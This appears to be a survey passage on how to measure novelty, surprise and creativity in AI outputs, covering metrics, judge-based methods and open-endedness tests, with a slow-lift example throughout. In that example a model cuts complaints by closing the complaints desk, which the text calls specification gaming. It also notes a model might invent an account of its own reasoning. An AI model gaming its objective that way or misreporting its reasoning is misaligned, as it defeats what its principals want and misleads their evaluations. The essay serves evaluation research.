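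The standard of value matters just as much. If the judges rate value by the number of recorded complaints, the closed desk's rating rises from 0 to 1. With the other ratings unchanged and the manual as the inspiring set, the second ratio rises to 4/8. If the inspiring set also includes the textbook, the ratio is 1/5, and the closed desk is the only answer that counts. An evaluator could compute the ratio under both standards and look closely at any answer that counts only when value is rated by recorded complaints.

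The random words do no harm here because someone gave them a value of 0. Ritchie's method does not produce these ratings, so human or model judges have to supply them.

The inspiring set is also hard to identify for a language model. Nobody can list the examples that led a model trained on trillions of words to suggest mirrors, whereas someone who writes a joke generator by hand can list the jokes that guided its design. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) thought these measures were more useful for designing creative programs than for assessing established ones, since a better score for a new version probably indicates progress. Evaluators could compare successive models against one fixed reference set without deciding whether any of the models is creative.

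### Surprise

A design can be surprising even if each of its features is common. Grace, Maher and colleagues treat surprise as a violated expectation, and Brown summarises the kinds of expectation they consider. People may expect a new design to fit a known category, continue a trend, or keep the usual relationship between two attributes. They may also expect their present categories to be sufficient, so a design that makes them reclassify older designs is surprising.

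If cheap remedies for slow lifts usually remove few complaints, a £50 mirror that removes half of them would break the pattern, even though neither the price nor the result is unusual by itself. A simple way to score such a break is −log₂ P, where P is the probability that an observer had given to what happened. An event with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1000 scores about 10.

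By this formula, noise is extremely surprising, because any particular string of random words is very improbable. Bayesian surprise, which Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi developed in the 2000s to model what attracts people's gaze, measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs instead. If P(h) is the observer's belief in hypothesis h before seeing x, and P(h | x) is the belief afterwards, then

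S(x) = Σₕ P(h | x) log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)]

Suppose an observer is 90% confident that a model proposes only changes to the lift, and gives 10% to the hypothesis that it also proposes solutions beyond the lift. Suppose also that the mirrors have a probability of 0.01 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second. Seeing the mirrors raises the observer's belief in the second hypothesis from 10% to 77%, and the Bayesian surprise is 1.8 bits. A string of random words might have a probability of one in a billion under either hypothesis. Its improbability amounts to 30 bits, but it doesn't change the observer's beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is zero.

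This is close to the definition by Espírito Santo and colleagues, in which an example is transformative if it makes a learner change its rule. Of the scores considered so far, it is the best suited to reframing. One weakness is that closing the desk also suggests that the model looks beyond the lift, so it could score as high as the mirrors. Another is that beliefs can shift only towards hypotheses the observer already had. If the observer had never considered remedies outside the lift, they would have nothing to update, and the mirrors would score zero. Anything else the evaluators had failed to imagine would also score zero.

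### Word sequences

The scores that are easiest to apply to a whole training corpus count n-grams (runs of n words) and ignore meaning. If a long n-gram in a model's output appears nowhere in the training corpus, the model did not copy it word for word. Some researchers have gone further and used the rarity of n-grams as a measure of creativity.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, compared this kind of rarity with the judgement of professional writers. For each word, they found the longest run of preceding words that appears in the corpus, and calculated how often that run continues with the same word:

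P(word | context) = count(context + word) / count(context)

They combined these probabilities into the perplexity of the whole expression, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), where N is the number of words. Rarer wording has higher perplexity. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been chosen from four equally likely options.

The main study used 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 that two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote from summaries of the same stories. The researchers chose these models because their training corpora, of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), are public. The 26 writers marked whether short expressions made sense alone, made sense in context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The main study and a small follow-up on two newer models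 produced 8,618 sets of ratings in total.

Rarity predicted creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in (logged) perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. Yet in about 91% of ratings for the rarest quarter of expressions, writers did not judge the expression creative. This does not make rarity useless, because the writers marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel. But an evaluator who flagged the rarest expressions would mostly flag uncreative ones.

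The score also missed some good writing. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised for its vividness and foreshadowing. By contrast, GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was very rare wording but did not fit its context.

In the human passages, rarity made no detectable difference to whether an expression fitted its context. In passages by OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer expressions were less likely to fit. The follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found an effect in the same direction, but it used only ten passages and the effect was not statistically significant.

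Reframing is even less likely than good prose to depend on rare wording. "The remedy need not involve the lift" uses plain words to drop the problem's central assumption. Shuffling the words of a motor catalogue would produce many new n-grams without expressing an idea.

### What scientists thought was new

Fiction may be a poor guide to research ideas. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the background of the scientists' own recent papers. The 6,749 scientists who responded returned 25,139 sets of ratings, which included novelty on a scale from 1 to 9.

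The researchers then tested seven automatic novelty scores, all of which compared a hypothesis with the background text the model had received. One used embeddings and the cosine distance. Another used the share of n-grams that the two texts do not have in common:

novelty = 1 − (n-grams in both texts) / (n-grams in either text)

A third measure was perplexity, here meaning how improbable the hypothesis is under a language model that has been given the background. Scores from four small models correlated closely with one another (0.84 to 0.94), but their average showed "little to no correlation" with the scientists' ratings of novelty.

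Bao and colleagues also took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which one scientist had rated one hypothesis as more novel than the other, and checked whether each score ranked the pair the same way. All seven scores performed near chance. Perfect agreement was unlikely, since conference reviewers agree on only about 61% of comparable pairs of papers. But the ratings were partly predictable, because a model they trained on other scientists' ratings chose the hypothesis rated more novel in 69% of pairs in biology.

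The choice of reference set may explain part of the failure. Scientists judge novelty against their knowledge of the field, while these scores used only the background to one paper. Scientists also gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own, so their own ideas were part of their reference sets. The result is strong evidence against using the prompt as the reference set, but weaker evidence against using the same formulas with a better reference set.

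The n-gram formula measures differences in wording rather than meaning, and a larger reference set would not fix this. Suppose the background says "the drug is associated with weight loss". Adding "not" before "associated" reverses the claim, but the two sentences still share five of their eight distinct two-word sequences, so the novelty score is 0.375. "People who take this medicine tend to get thinner" means nearly the same as the original but shares no two-word sequence with it, so it scores 1. This matters in practice because Bao and colleagues found that every model they tested proposed hypotheses of no effect less often than the human authors did. If a model started proposing them, its n-gram score would rise little.

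Noise is a problem for another of the seven scores, which averages −log P over the words of a hypothesis, using their frequencies in the background text. Any word missing from that text gets a probability of 10⁻⁸, so it counts as 18.4 in the average whether it is a well-chosen technical term or an irrelevant word.

Some evidence supports using perplexity. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) analysed 8,005 conference papers and found that those with higher perplexity received better average reviews. The correlations were at least 0.03, a value that would explain only about a tenth of one per cent of the variation in ratings. The relationship was clearer at the extremes, as high-perplexity papers were more likely to receive very positive ratings, and award-winning papers had higher perplexity than others. Perplexity may therefore provide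 a weak signal across thousands of finished papers. However, the researchers who wrote the conference papers had already removed most of the nonsense, and the ratings measured quality rather than novelty.

### Comparing meaning instead of wording

Since n-gram scores mistake rewording for novelty, the obvious repair is to compare meanings. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, defined novelty as the smallest cosine distance between an output and any document in the model's training corpus. Their method works in three stages:

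1. Search the corpus for the 100 passages closest in meaning to the output.
2. Split the output into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens, and find the best match for each chunk among those passages.
3. Divide each similarity score by the median score for human writing of the same kind and length that was not in the corpus.

A result of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as human writing typically is, and a lower result means the output is more novel. The third stage keeps biases in the search, such as a preference for short documents, from distorting comparisons.

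Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that a nonsensical output is "trivially" novel by this definition, so in their tests on mathematics, factual questions and rewriting they kept only outputs that passed a correctness check. The check was not strict. When asked about swallowing gum, one model replied that it can cause a blockage, and the researchers counted this as correct even though the reference answer was that the gum passes through the digestive system. That reply scored 0.51, which is very novel, while another model's statement that swallowing gum is harmless scored 4.88. If a doubtful claim passes the correctness check, its oddness counts as novelty.

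In the same tests, SmolLM2 models with 360 million parameters produced more novel outputs than those with 1.7 billion, perhaps because larger models memorise more. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for leading ones. If it did, the score would tend to fall as models became more capable, which would be a serious drawback in a warning signal.

*GENIE* (2026) divides novelty into features. For stories, these are character, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. A language model writes questions about the prompt, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each question to a feature. Another model answers the questions for the new story and for every story in a reference set that the evaluator chooses. The novelty of story d on question q is the average difference between its answer and the others:

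G(d, q) = (1/|D|) Σₚ dissim(a_d, aₚ)

Here D is the reference set, a_d is the new story's answer and aₚ is the answer from story p. Each feature's score is the average over its questions. Because features are scored separately, a story can be rated as having an original setting and a stale plot.

To test the method, the researchers took 100 stories, changed one feature at a time, and also paraphrased them. A good measure should give a different score when the plot or setting changes, but not when the story is only paraphrased. The table shows some of the effect sizes, which are average changes in score divided by their standard deviation.

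| Measure | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Cosine distance between embeddings | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Creativity Index (n-grams) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Compression ratio (repeated text) | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.25 |

The Creativity Index, a published n-gram measure, changed more when a story was paraphrased than when it was given a new plot. Cosine distance did too, though paraphrasing changed it little enough to pass the researchers' robustness test. GENIE did much better, but the comparison favoured it because the edits changed the features it scores. The researchers have tested GENIE only on stories, and they first removed incoherent ones because these could have "artificially high novelty".

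The reference set still needs care. In a separate experiment, one prompting method appeared to raise novelty the most, but its stories were about 100 words long, while those in the reference set were nearly 500. *GENIE* warns against treating this as a fair comparison.

This approach could miss reframing in the lift example. GENIE leaves out answers such as "not applicable" so that a story gets no credit for omitting a point. If one question is which part of the lift the remedy changes, the answer for the mirrors is "not applicable", and the method would discard the evidence that the model had dropped the assumption.

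Evaluators could avoid this by writing the questions themselves from their list of assumptions and requirements. "Does the remedy change the lift?" would distinguish the mirrors from the motor, and "Does it make the wait less annoying?" would distinguish the mirrors from the closed desk. Random words would fail the second question. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would detect only departures from assumptions the evaluators had listed.

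## Using judges to rate creativity

Automatic scores don't measure whether an output is good, so someone else has to judge that. Evaluators of creative software have usually asked people to do this, and many now ask language models. Evaluation practice has been lax. *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (Jordanous, 2012) surveyed 75 programs presented as creative by their makers and found that only about a third of the makers had assessed how creative their programs were.

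### Skill, appreciation and imagination

In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* (2008), Colton argued that judges should look at how a program works as well as what it produces. He asked them to look for skill, appreciation and imagination, which he called the creative tripod.

In *Computational Creativity* (2012), Colton and Wiggins illustrate the tripod with a program that writes poems by changing one random word in a template. Its programmer reads a thousand of the poems and publishes the best. The program shows little skill, because a person wrote the template. It shows no appreciation, because the programmer chooses what to publish, and no imagination, because it never alters the template or breaks a rule. Colton and Wiggins treat the three qualities as a bare minimum, so a program that shows all of them might still not be creative.

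The tripod would not distinguish helpful reframing from specification gaming in the slow lift example. To close the complaints desk, a model has to understand how the landlord counts complaints, see that closing the desk would lower the count, and drop the assumption that the remedy must involve the lift. A judge could reasonably call that skilful, appreciative and imaginative. The tripod also does not specify who should judge. Jordanous points out that Colton applied it to two of his own programs and found both creative.

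### A trivial program that passes

Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, tested the tripod and Ritchie's criteria together with a thought experiment. He imagined a program called RASTER, whose task is to produce recognisable black-and-white pictures. It works like this:

1. Fill a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with black and white at random.
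2. Fetch a random picture from the web and convert it to black and white.
3. Measure the difference between the two.
4. If the difference is small enough, output the random grid. Otherwise, start again.

Ventura uses one rating, recognisability, for both typicality and value, and gives RASTER no inspiring set. This makes 15 of Ritchie's 18 criteria redundant or inapplicable. RASTER passes the other three because its pictures have a high average rating, nearly all of them rate highly, and none repeats an example from an inspiring set. Ventura argues that RASTER also has all three parts of the tripod: imagination in its random search, appreciation in its comparison with a picture from the web, and skill in its recognisable output.

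He concludes that RASTER is definitely not creative and that the criteria need strengthening. He suggests, among other things, measuring efficiency as the share of a program's attempts that it keeps. RASTER would fail badly, since the number of possible grids has more than 47,000 digits. But a program that skipped the random grid and returned the converted web picture would be very efficient and would still pass all three of Ritchie's criteria.

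A sceptical judge could refuse to call random search imagination. The verdict would then depend on how strictly the judge reads "imagination", which the tripod does not specify. Ventura also notes that Colton requires a program only to be perceived as having the three qualities, so a program might pass by promoting itself without having them. This matters more for language models than for the painting programs of 2008, because a language model can write a persuasive account of its own originality.

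### Defining creativity first

Jordanous thought that judges struggled partly because nobody had told them what "creative" meant. Her Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems (SPECS) has three steps:

1. State what it means to be creative, first in general and then in the field in question.
2. Turn that definition into separate standards.
3. Test the system against each standard and report the results.

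For the first step, she recommends 14 components of creativity. To find them, she compared sixty years of academic papers about creativity with papers on other subjects, picked out 694 words that were unusually common in the creativity papers, and sorted those words into themes. The components include originality, value, domain competence, dealing with uncertainty, and social interaction.

She tried the procedure on four programs that improvise music. She weighted the components using a questionnaire answered by 34 people, most of them musicians. Six judges who could all improvise and program then studied two systems each. For each system, they had half an hour with recordings and a paper on how it worked, then rated it from 0 to 10 on every component. GenJam, a jazz program, came first with a weighted average of 5.0, while the others scored between 2.4 and 3.3.

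Only three judges rated each system, too few for most statistical tests. A system could also score well without much novelty by playing familiar music responsively, because social interaction counted for 14.9% of the total and originality for 5.8%.

SPECS allows other definitions, as long as the evaluator states and justifies them. Someone testing for reframing could define it as dropping an assumed constraint while keeping the requirements, and set a separate standard for each part. Closing the complaints desk would meet the first standard but not the second. Adding the two results would hide the failure, and Jordanous warns that a single total may mislead.

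### Panels of experts

Psychologists often measure creativity without defining it. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile developed in the early 1980s, experts in a field independently rate a set of works. If their ratings agree well enough, researchers accept the average as a measure of creativity.

Agreement among experts shows that they share a standard, but that standard may be bad for detecting reframing. A panel of lift engineers might agree that mirrors have nothing to do with slow lifts, just as Semmelweis's contemporaries largely rejected hand-washing.

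Disagreement can carry information too. In 2011, Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, proposed a measure of how far a work divides its audience. If wᵢ is how much better or worse the work makes person i feel, from −1 to 1, and m is the average over n people, then

divisiveness = (1/n) Σᵢ |wᵢ − m|

Suppose five judges give the mirrors 0.8 and five give them −0.8. The average is 0 and the divisiveness is 0.8. An idea that leaves everyone indifferent also averages 0, but its divisiveness is 0. An evaluator could read the most divisive answers, since some of them may break a rule that only half the panel holds. Careless rating would also raise divisiveness, so it works better for choosing which answers to read than for measuring reframing.

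### Turing-style comparisons

In Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Creativity researchers have usually kept the comparison but dropped the questioning. Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins, for example, played people extracts of human and machine music and asked them to tell the two apart. In Boden's still looser version for art, a program passes if people cannot distinguish its work from a human's, or if they see as much aesthetic value in it.

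Pease and Colton think that dropping the questions removes most of the test's power, and they have five further objections.

- The test penalises unfamiliar styles. Listeners can tell a Chinese percussionist's music from an African drummer's without thinking either is less creative.
- It hides context that affects the verdict. One poetry reviewer said she would find a certain poem about childbirth mediocre if a mother had written it, but insightful if a man had.
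- It rewards surface tricks, such as a random wobble that makes a computer's line look hand-drawn.
- It encourages pastiche, because imitating human work is an easy way to pass for human.
- If the judge may ask searching questions, the test is too hard for any existing program.

The last objection is out of date, since current chat models answer such questions fluently. Among other questions, Pease and Colton suggested asking a computer artist to change the rules of Impressionism and then draw something in the new style, which is close to a direct test of transformation.

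Their other objections still hold, and the comparison is especially unsuitable as a warning. Closing the complaints desk would pass, because a human manager under pressure might do the same. But a reframing that no person would have thought of might reveal that a machine produced it, and so fail.

### Judges who know a machine made it

Boden mentions critics who admired a piece of art and took back their praise when they learned that a computer had made it. Colton and Wiggins cite studies that observed this kind of bias. They also cite anecdotal evidence that people admired board games more because a program called Ludi had invented them. Jordanous adds that researchers who are keen on creative software may give it too much credit. Colton, Cook and colleagues say in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops* that Turing-style comparisons have made the bias against software worse.

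The usual remedy is to hide who made the work, but this generally means hiding how they made it. Colton and Wiggins object that judges then reward naive programs. They describe a "latent heat effect", named after how melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. As programmers hand more decisions to a program, its output may not improve at first and may get worse. In one of their examples, readers would see the poems of a program that invented its own templates and standard of beauty as worse than those of a simple template-filler.

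If a model's first attempts at reframing are clumsy, an early warning based on ratings of the finished product could miss the change it was meant to detect. Evaluators could avoid some of the bias while still showing judges the process by mixing the model's working with working by people on the same problem, all in one format.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to try to measure creativity without judges. Colton and colleagues call creativity an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that even people who understand it keep disagreeing about its proper use. Colton and Wiggins define their field, computational creativity, by behaviours that "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". If creativity depends partly on an audience's judgement, it can't be measured without an audience.

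This is a good defence of using judges in art, but recognising a reframing depends less on judges' opinions. Anyone with a written list of assumptions can check whether a remedy changes the lift, and judgement is needed only to decide whether the remedy still serves the tenants.

### Language models as judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate thousands of answers. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 17 models from 2023 to 2025 on eight existing tests of creativity in writing, mathematics, coding and idea generation, and groups the scores under quality, novelty and diversity. Five of the tests use a model judge for at least one score.

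Before trusting a model judge, they checked whether people agreed with one another. Their measure was Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If judges agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.5. For ratings on a scale, the researchers used a weighted version of κ that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

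Hou and colleagues left out scores with agreement below 0.4, a level they describe as moderate. Originality fell below this cut-off on questions from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a long-established set of psychological tests, so they dropped it from that task. One of these questions asks what would happen if people suddenly lost the ability to sleep. They also dropped two types of question that annotators found too subjective.

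Dropping the originality rating made the remaining scores more reliable, but the task no longer measures originality. The story-writing test still does, but the researchers kept only the questions on which experts had agreed. A benchmark built this way will favour the kinds of novelty that people already know how to recognise.

The samples for checking the model judges were small:

| Task | Items that people rated |
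|---|---|
| Unusual uses for everyday objects | 88 uses |
| Torrance questions | 42 answers |
| Programming | 60 solutions |
| Short stories | 36 stories |
| Mathematics, novelty | 48 solutions |
| Mathematics, correctness | 78 solutions |

For the subjective ratings, the researchers left out one annotator at a time and checked whether the model or the omitted annotator came closer to the remaining annotators. The model was given a small allowance and passed if it won more than half of these comparisons. The researchers started with an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, and where it failed, they tried GPT-4.1 or other setups. Testing several candidates makes it more likely that one will pass. A pass also shows only that the model can stand in for one of these annotators, so it may share their blind spots.

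In early trials on the Torrance questions, the model judges gave higher scores to longer answers and failed to penalise answers that repeated one idea in different words. The researchers reduced both problems by trimming the answers before scoring. For stories, they told the judge to be "extra harsh" and said that most of its verdicts should be negative, so the pass rates partly reflect the prompt.

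In the coding test, a model lists the techniques in each program, and the novelty score is the share of those techniques that human solutions to the same problem had not used. When the problems banned five common techniques, GPT-4.1 produced no program that both worked and obeyed the bans, yet its novelty score was 1.0, the maximum. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense would also get the maximum score.

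The novelty scores were also inconsistent with one another. Across the 17 models, scores for surprise in stories had a correlation of −0.25 with scores for new techniques in code. Averaging them does not give a general measure of novelty, let alone of reframing.

### What the judge needs to see

Ritchie has argued that judges should look only at products, because people normally judge human creativity that way and cannot observe another person's thought process. This approach works badly for reframing, because a judge who sees only the answer does not know how the problem was first posed.

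| What the judge sees | Mirrors in the lobby | Closed complaints desk |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | A decorating tip | An office closure |
| Also the instruction to reduce complaints | A way to cut complaints without touching the lift | A way to cut complaints without touching the lift |
| Also what the landlord wanted | A helpful reframing | Specification gaming |
| Also the working | Perhaps a stock remedy, or perhaps the result of questioning the assumption | Perhaps an oversight, or perhaps a deliberate trick |

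The mathematics task in *CreativityPrism* comes closest to this arrangement. Annotators saw the problem, some known solutions and every step of the new one. They had instructions to look for different methods and assumptions, and their agreement on novelty was high enough for the researchers to keep the score. This is encouraging, although competition mathematics may be easier to judge than questions about a world without sleep. Under the instructions, a much simpler solution also counted as different, even if it did not reframe the problem.

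Showing judges the model's working would also let them credit a promising change of assumption that never reached the final answer, a failure that Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani observed. But the working should be a record of drafts and actions rather than the model's own commentary, which could mislead. Colton and Wiggins want creative software to explain itself to its audience, and allow that the explanation "may involve elements of fiction". An evaluator who accepted such an explanation could credit a model with a reframing that it made up after producing its answer.

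## Measuring whether novelty continues

The scores discussed so far apply to one answer at a time, so they can't distinguish a building manager who thinks of lobby mirrors and then runs out of ideas from one who keeps finding new remedies for years. Artificial life researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, because simulated evolution tends to stop producing anything new, while evolution on Earth apparently hasn't stopped.

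### Counting what lasts

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's approach, called evolutionary activity statistics, assumes that a useful innovation tends to survive. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, begin by choosing the components to track, such as genotypes (complete sets of genes) or families of species. The method then has four steps:

1. Give each component i a counter, aᵢ(t), and add one for every time step in which the component exists.
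2. Count the components present at time t. This is the diversity, D(t).
3. Add up the counters of those components and divide by D(t). This is the mean activity, Ā_cum(t).
4. Choose a narrow band, from a₀ to a₁, around the lowest counter values that suggest a component survived because it was useful. Add up the counters inside the band and divide by D(t). This is the new activity, A_new(t).

Suppose three remedies have been in use in a building for 10, 4 and 1 months. Diversity is 3 and mean activity is 5. If the band runs from 3 to 5 months, only the four-month remedy counts as a new success, so new activity is 4/3.

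A component can also last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen parent reproduces in the shadow with the same mutation rate, and whenever a creature dies, a random member of the shadow population dies too. Nothing in the shadow survives because it is useful, so its counters measure how much activity chance alone produces. The researchers subtracted this amount from the real run's activity and also used the shadow to decide where to put the band.

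They sorted the results into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every shadow run |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, never reached class 3. When the mutation rate was near its maximum, almost every newborn had a new genotype, but none lasted longer than expected by chance, so Echo fell into class 1. Unlike the distance scores, which are highest for noise, this classification does not count noise as continuing novelty.

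The evidence from fossils is weaker. Nobody can run a shadow model of the Earth's evolution, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils had been successful. They acknowledge that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which could account for some of the growth in diversity.

### A simulation that passed

Geb was the first artificial system to reach the top class. It is a world of at most 400 agents whose neural networks evolve as the agents mate with and kill one another. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon tracked pieces of the genetic rules that build those networks. In a typical run of six million time steps, diversity levelled off but mean activity kept rising. Channon counted this as a variant of class 3 because total activity grew without apparent limit.

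Channon then found two flaws in the test. First, the shadow starts as a copy of the real population but drifts, and after millions of steps it is too different to be a fair comparison. Channon therefore reset the shadow to match the real run every thousand steps, and counted a component only when it survived in the real run and died out in the shadow. Second, when diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies will raise the mean indefinitely. The median is harder to distort. Geb still passed the revised test.

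The median can mislead too. If a manager keeps ten old remedies in use and occasionally tries an eleventh, the median counter rises every month although little is new. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues make this objection in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019) and add that it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being what researchers mean by open-ended. But Channon cites experiments in which Stout and Spector tried and failed to pass the test with unlifelike systems. Stout and Spector used Channon's revised test, so the two claims may not conflict.

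### Four quantities instead of a pass mark

Dolson and colleagues think open-endedness is a matter of degree, so their toolbox reports four quantities. They replace the shadow with a simpler filter, which keeps a component only if it still has descendants a fixed number of generations later. Let F be the set of components that pass the filter now, F′ the set that passed at the previous check, and S the set of all that passed at any earlier check.

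- Change is the number of components in F that are not in F′.
- Novelty is the number of components in F that are not in S.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any component in F. A site in a genome is informative if removing it makes the organism less fit.
- Ecology is −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is component c's share of F. It is high when many components have similar shares.

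Suppose a building had potted plants two years ago, mirrors and seats last month, and mirrors and potted plants this month. Change is 1 because the plants were not there last month, but novelty is 0 because the building had used them before.

In one simulation, strings of 20 bits evolved towards higher fitness. When the researchers penalised strings for resembling one another, change stayed high, but novelty at the end was no greater than in runs without the penalty. The population was probably cycling through old solutions. An evaluator could compare change with novelty in the same way to detect a language model that cycles through a fixed set of ideas.

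Only the runs with a high mutation rate were still reliably producing novelty at the end, and they also had much lower complexity. Dolson and colleagues explain that frequent mutation let some new lineages survive the filter by chance. Their filter is easier to apply than a shadow, but it lets more noise through.

Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, also found that novelty, complexity and adaptation are loosely related and sometimes diverge. They followed one simulated population through 101 rounds of evolution, in which ten distinct body forms appeared. They chose that population from 40 because of its unusual shape, so the study doesn't show how common such divergence is.

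### Distance from an archive

Novelty can also guide a search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. In a maze whose only route out begins by leading away from the exit, for example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit will stay in a dead end. Their method, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The score is

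ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the new behaviour and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour among the current population and an archive of past behaviours. If k is 3 and the nearest neighbours are at distances 2, 3 and 7, the score is 4. The choice of k is arbitrary, and *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on the method, says researchers find a value by experiment.

This resembles Maher and Fisher's distance to the nearest earlier design, except that the reference set grows as the search proceeds, so a repeated idea scores lower. But the score can stay high without much invention. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* suggests that the search returns to areas it has already explored, because some parts are always emptier than others. The problem is worse if the space of behaviours has no edge. Suppose a robot drives in a straight line across an endless plain and adds its position to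 the archive every metre. With k = 3, its nearest neighbours are soon 1, 2 and 3 metres behind it, and its score stays at 2 for ever.

### An observer who keeps learning

The robot's positions are all new, but anyone who has watched it for a minute can predict them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines open-endedness in terms of prediction. A system S produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂ and so on. An observer O who has seen the first t artifacts uses a statistical model, X̂ₜ, to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ ] denotes an average over random outcomes.

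The system is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

If the observer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, for every later artifact there must be an even later one that the observer would predict less well.

The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀T > t′ > t : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is learnable if an observer who has seen more of its history always predicts a given future artifact better than one who has seen less. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable to that observer. Hughes and colleagues give the informal example of a research student reading another laboratory's papers in order. Each paper helps the student predict the next, but a student who stopped early would find the later ones increasingly hard to predict.

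An evaluator could estimate these losses by training a predictor on a model's outputs and saving copies of the predictor during training. Suppose the average losses are as follows.

| Outputs the predictor has seen | Loss on output 200 | Loss on output 400 | Loss on output 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 150 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 |

Losses that increase along each row are evidence of novelty, and losses that decrease down each column are evidence of learnability. Hughes and colleagues also suggest asking people or language models to judge both properties, and they allow a looser version of learnability in which the loss occasionally increases.

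### Random digits and a finite catalogue

For example, an observer might try to predict a machine that prints random digits from 0 to 9, each with equal probability. The loss is the observer's surprise at each digit, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the observer gave that digit. An observer who wrongly expects a 7 half the time, and the other nine digits equally often, has an average loss of 3.85 bits. This falls towards log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, as the observer learns the true odds, so the machine is learnable until the observer knows them.

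A sequence of random digits fails the first condition, novelty, because later digits are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The millionth digit has the same odds as the eleventh, so an observer that stops learning after ten digits expects the same loss on both.

If someone keeps changing the odds arbitrarily, each change may surprise the observer, but the old odds don't help predict the next ones. A longer history doesn't make the changes easier to predict, so the machine fails the learnability condition instead.

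The other case is a catalogue of 1,000 lift remedies, arranged from the simplest to the most complex. Novelty must hold for every T, and it fails at T = 1,000 because no entries remain. The catalogue still looks novel for a long time, since an observer that stops learning after ten entries finds entry 500 harder to predict than entry 100. Restarting the catalogue would not help, because this observer's losses would repeat without exceeding their earlier maximum.

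The catalogue is learnable if earlier entries help with later ones and the observer remembers them. If the catalogue is large enough, a human reader will forget earlier entries before reaching the end. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, however many articles they have read.

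They argue similarly that a language model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be endlessly novel to an observer who can model that dataset, although it may seem so to a person with an ordinary memory. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker if the model is retrained on new data or can use new material in its prompt. The argument therefore does not settle what an agent can do if it runs experiments and keeps notes on the results.

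### Who is watching, and for how long

Under this definition, the same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. Hughes and colleagues count the successive versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended to human experts, who kept seeing stronger play and could learn from it. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new. An average player might eventually stop learning because the moves had become too strange.

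Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once someone fixes the observer. This is reasonable, and an obvious observer for safety evaluators is a predictor built from their own expectations. But if a system's outputs became too advanced for that observer to learn from, the system would no longer count as open-ended. A score combining novelty and learnability could therefore fall just as the evaluators stopped understanding what the system was doing. They should report the two separately, and treat high novelty with falling learnability as a reason for concern.

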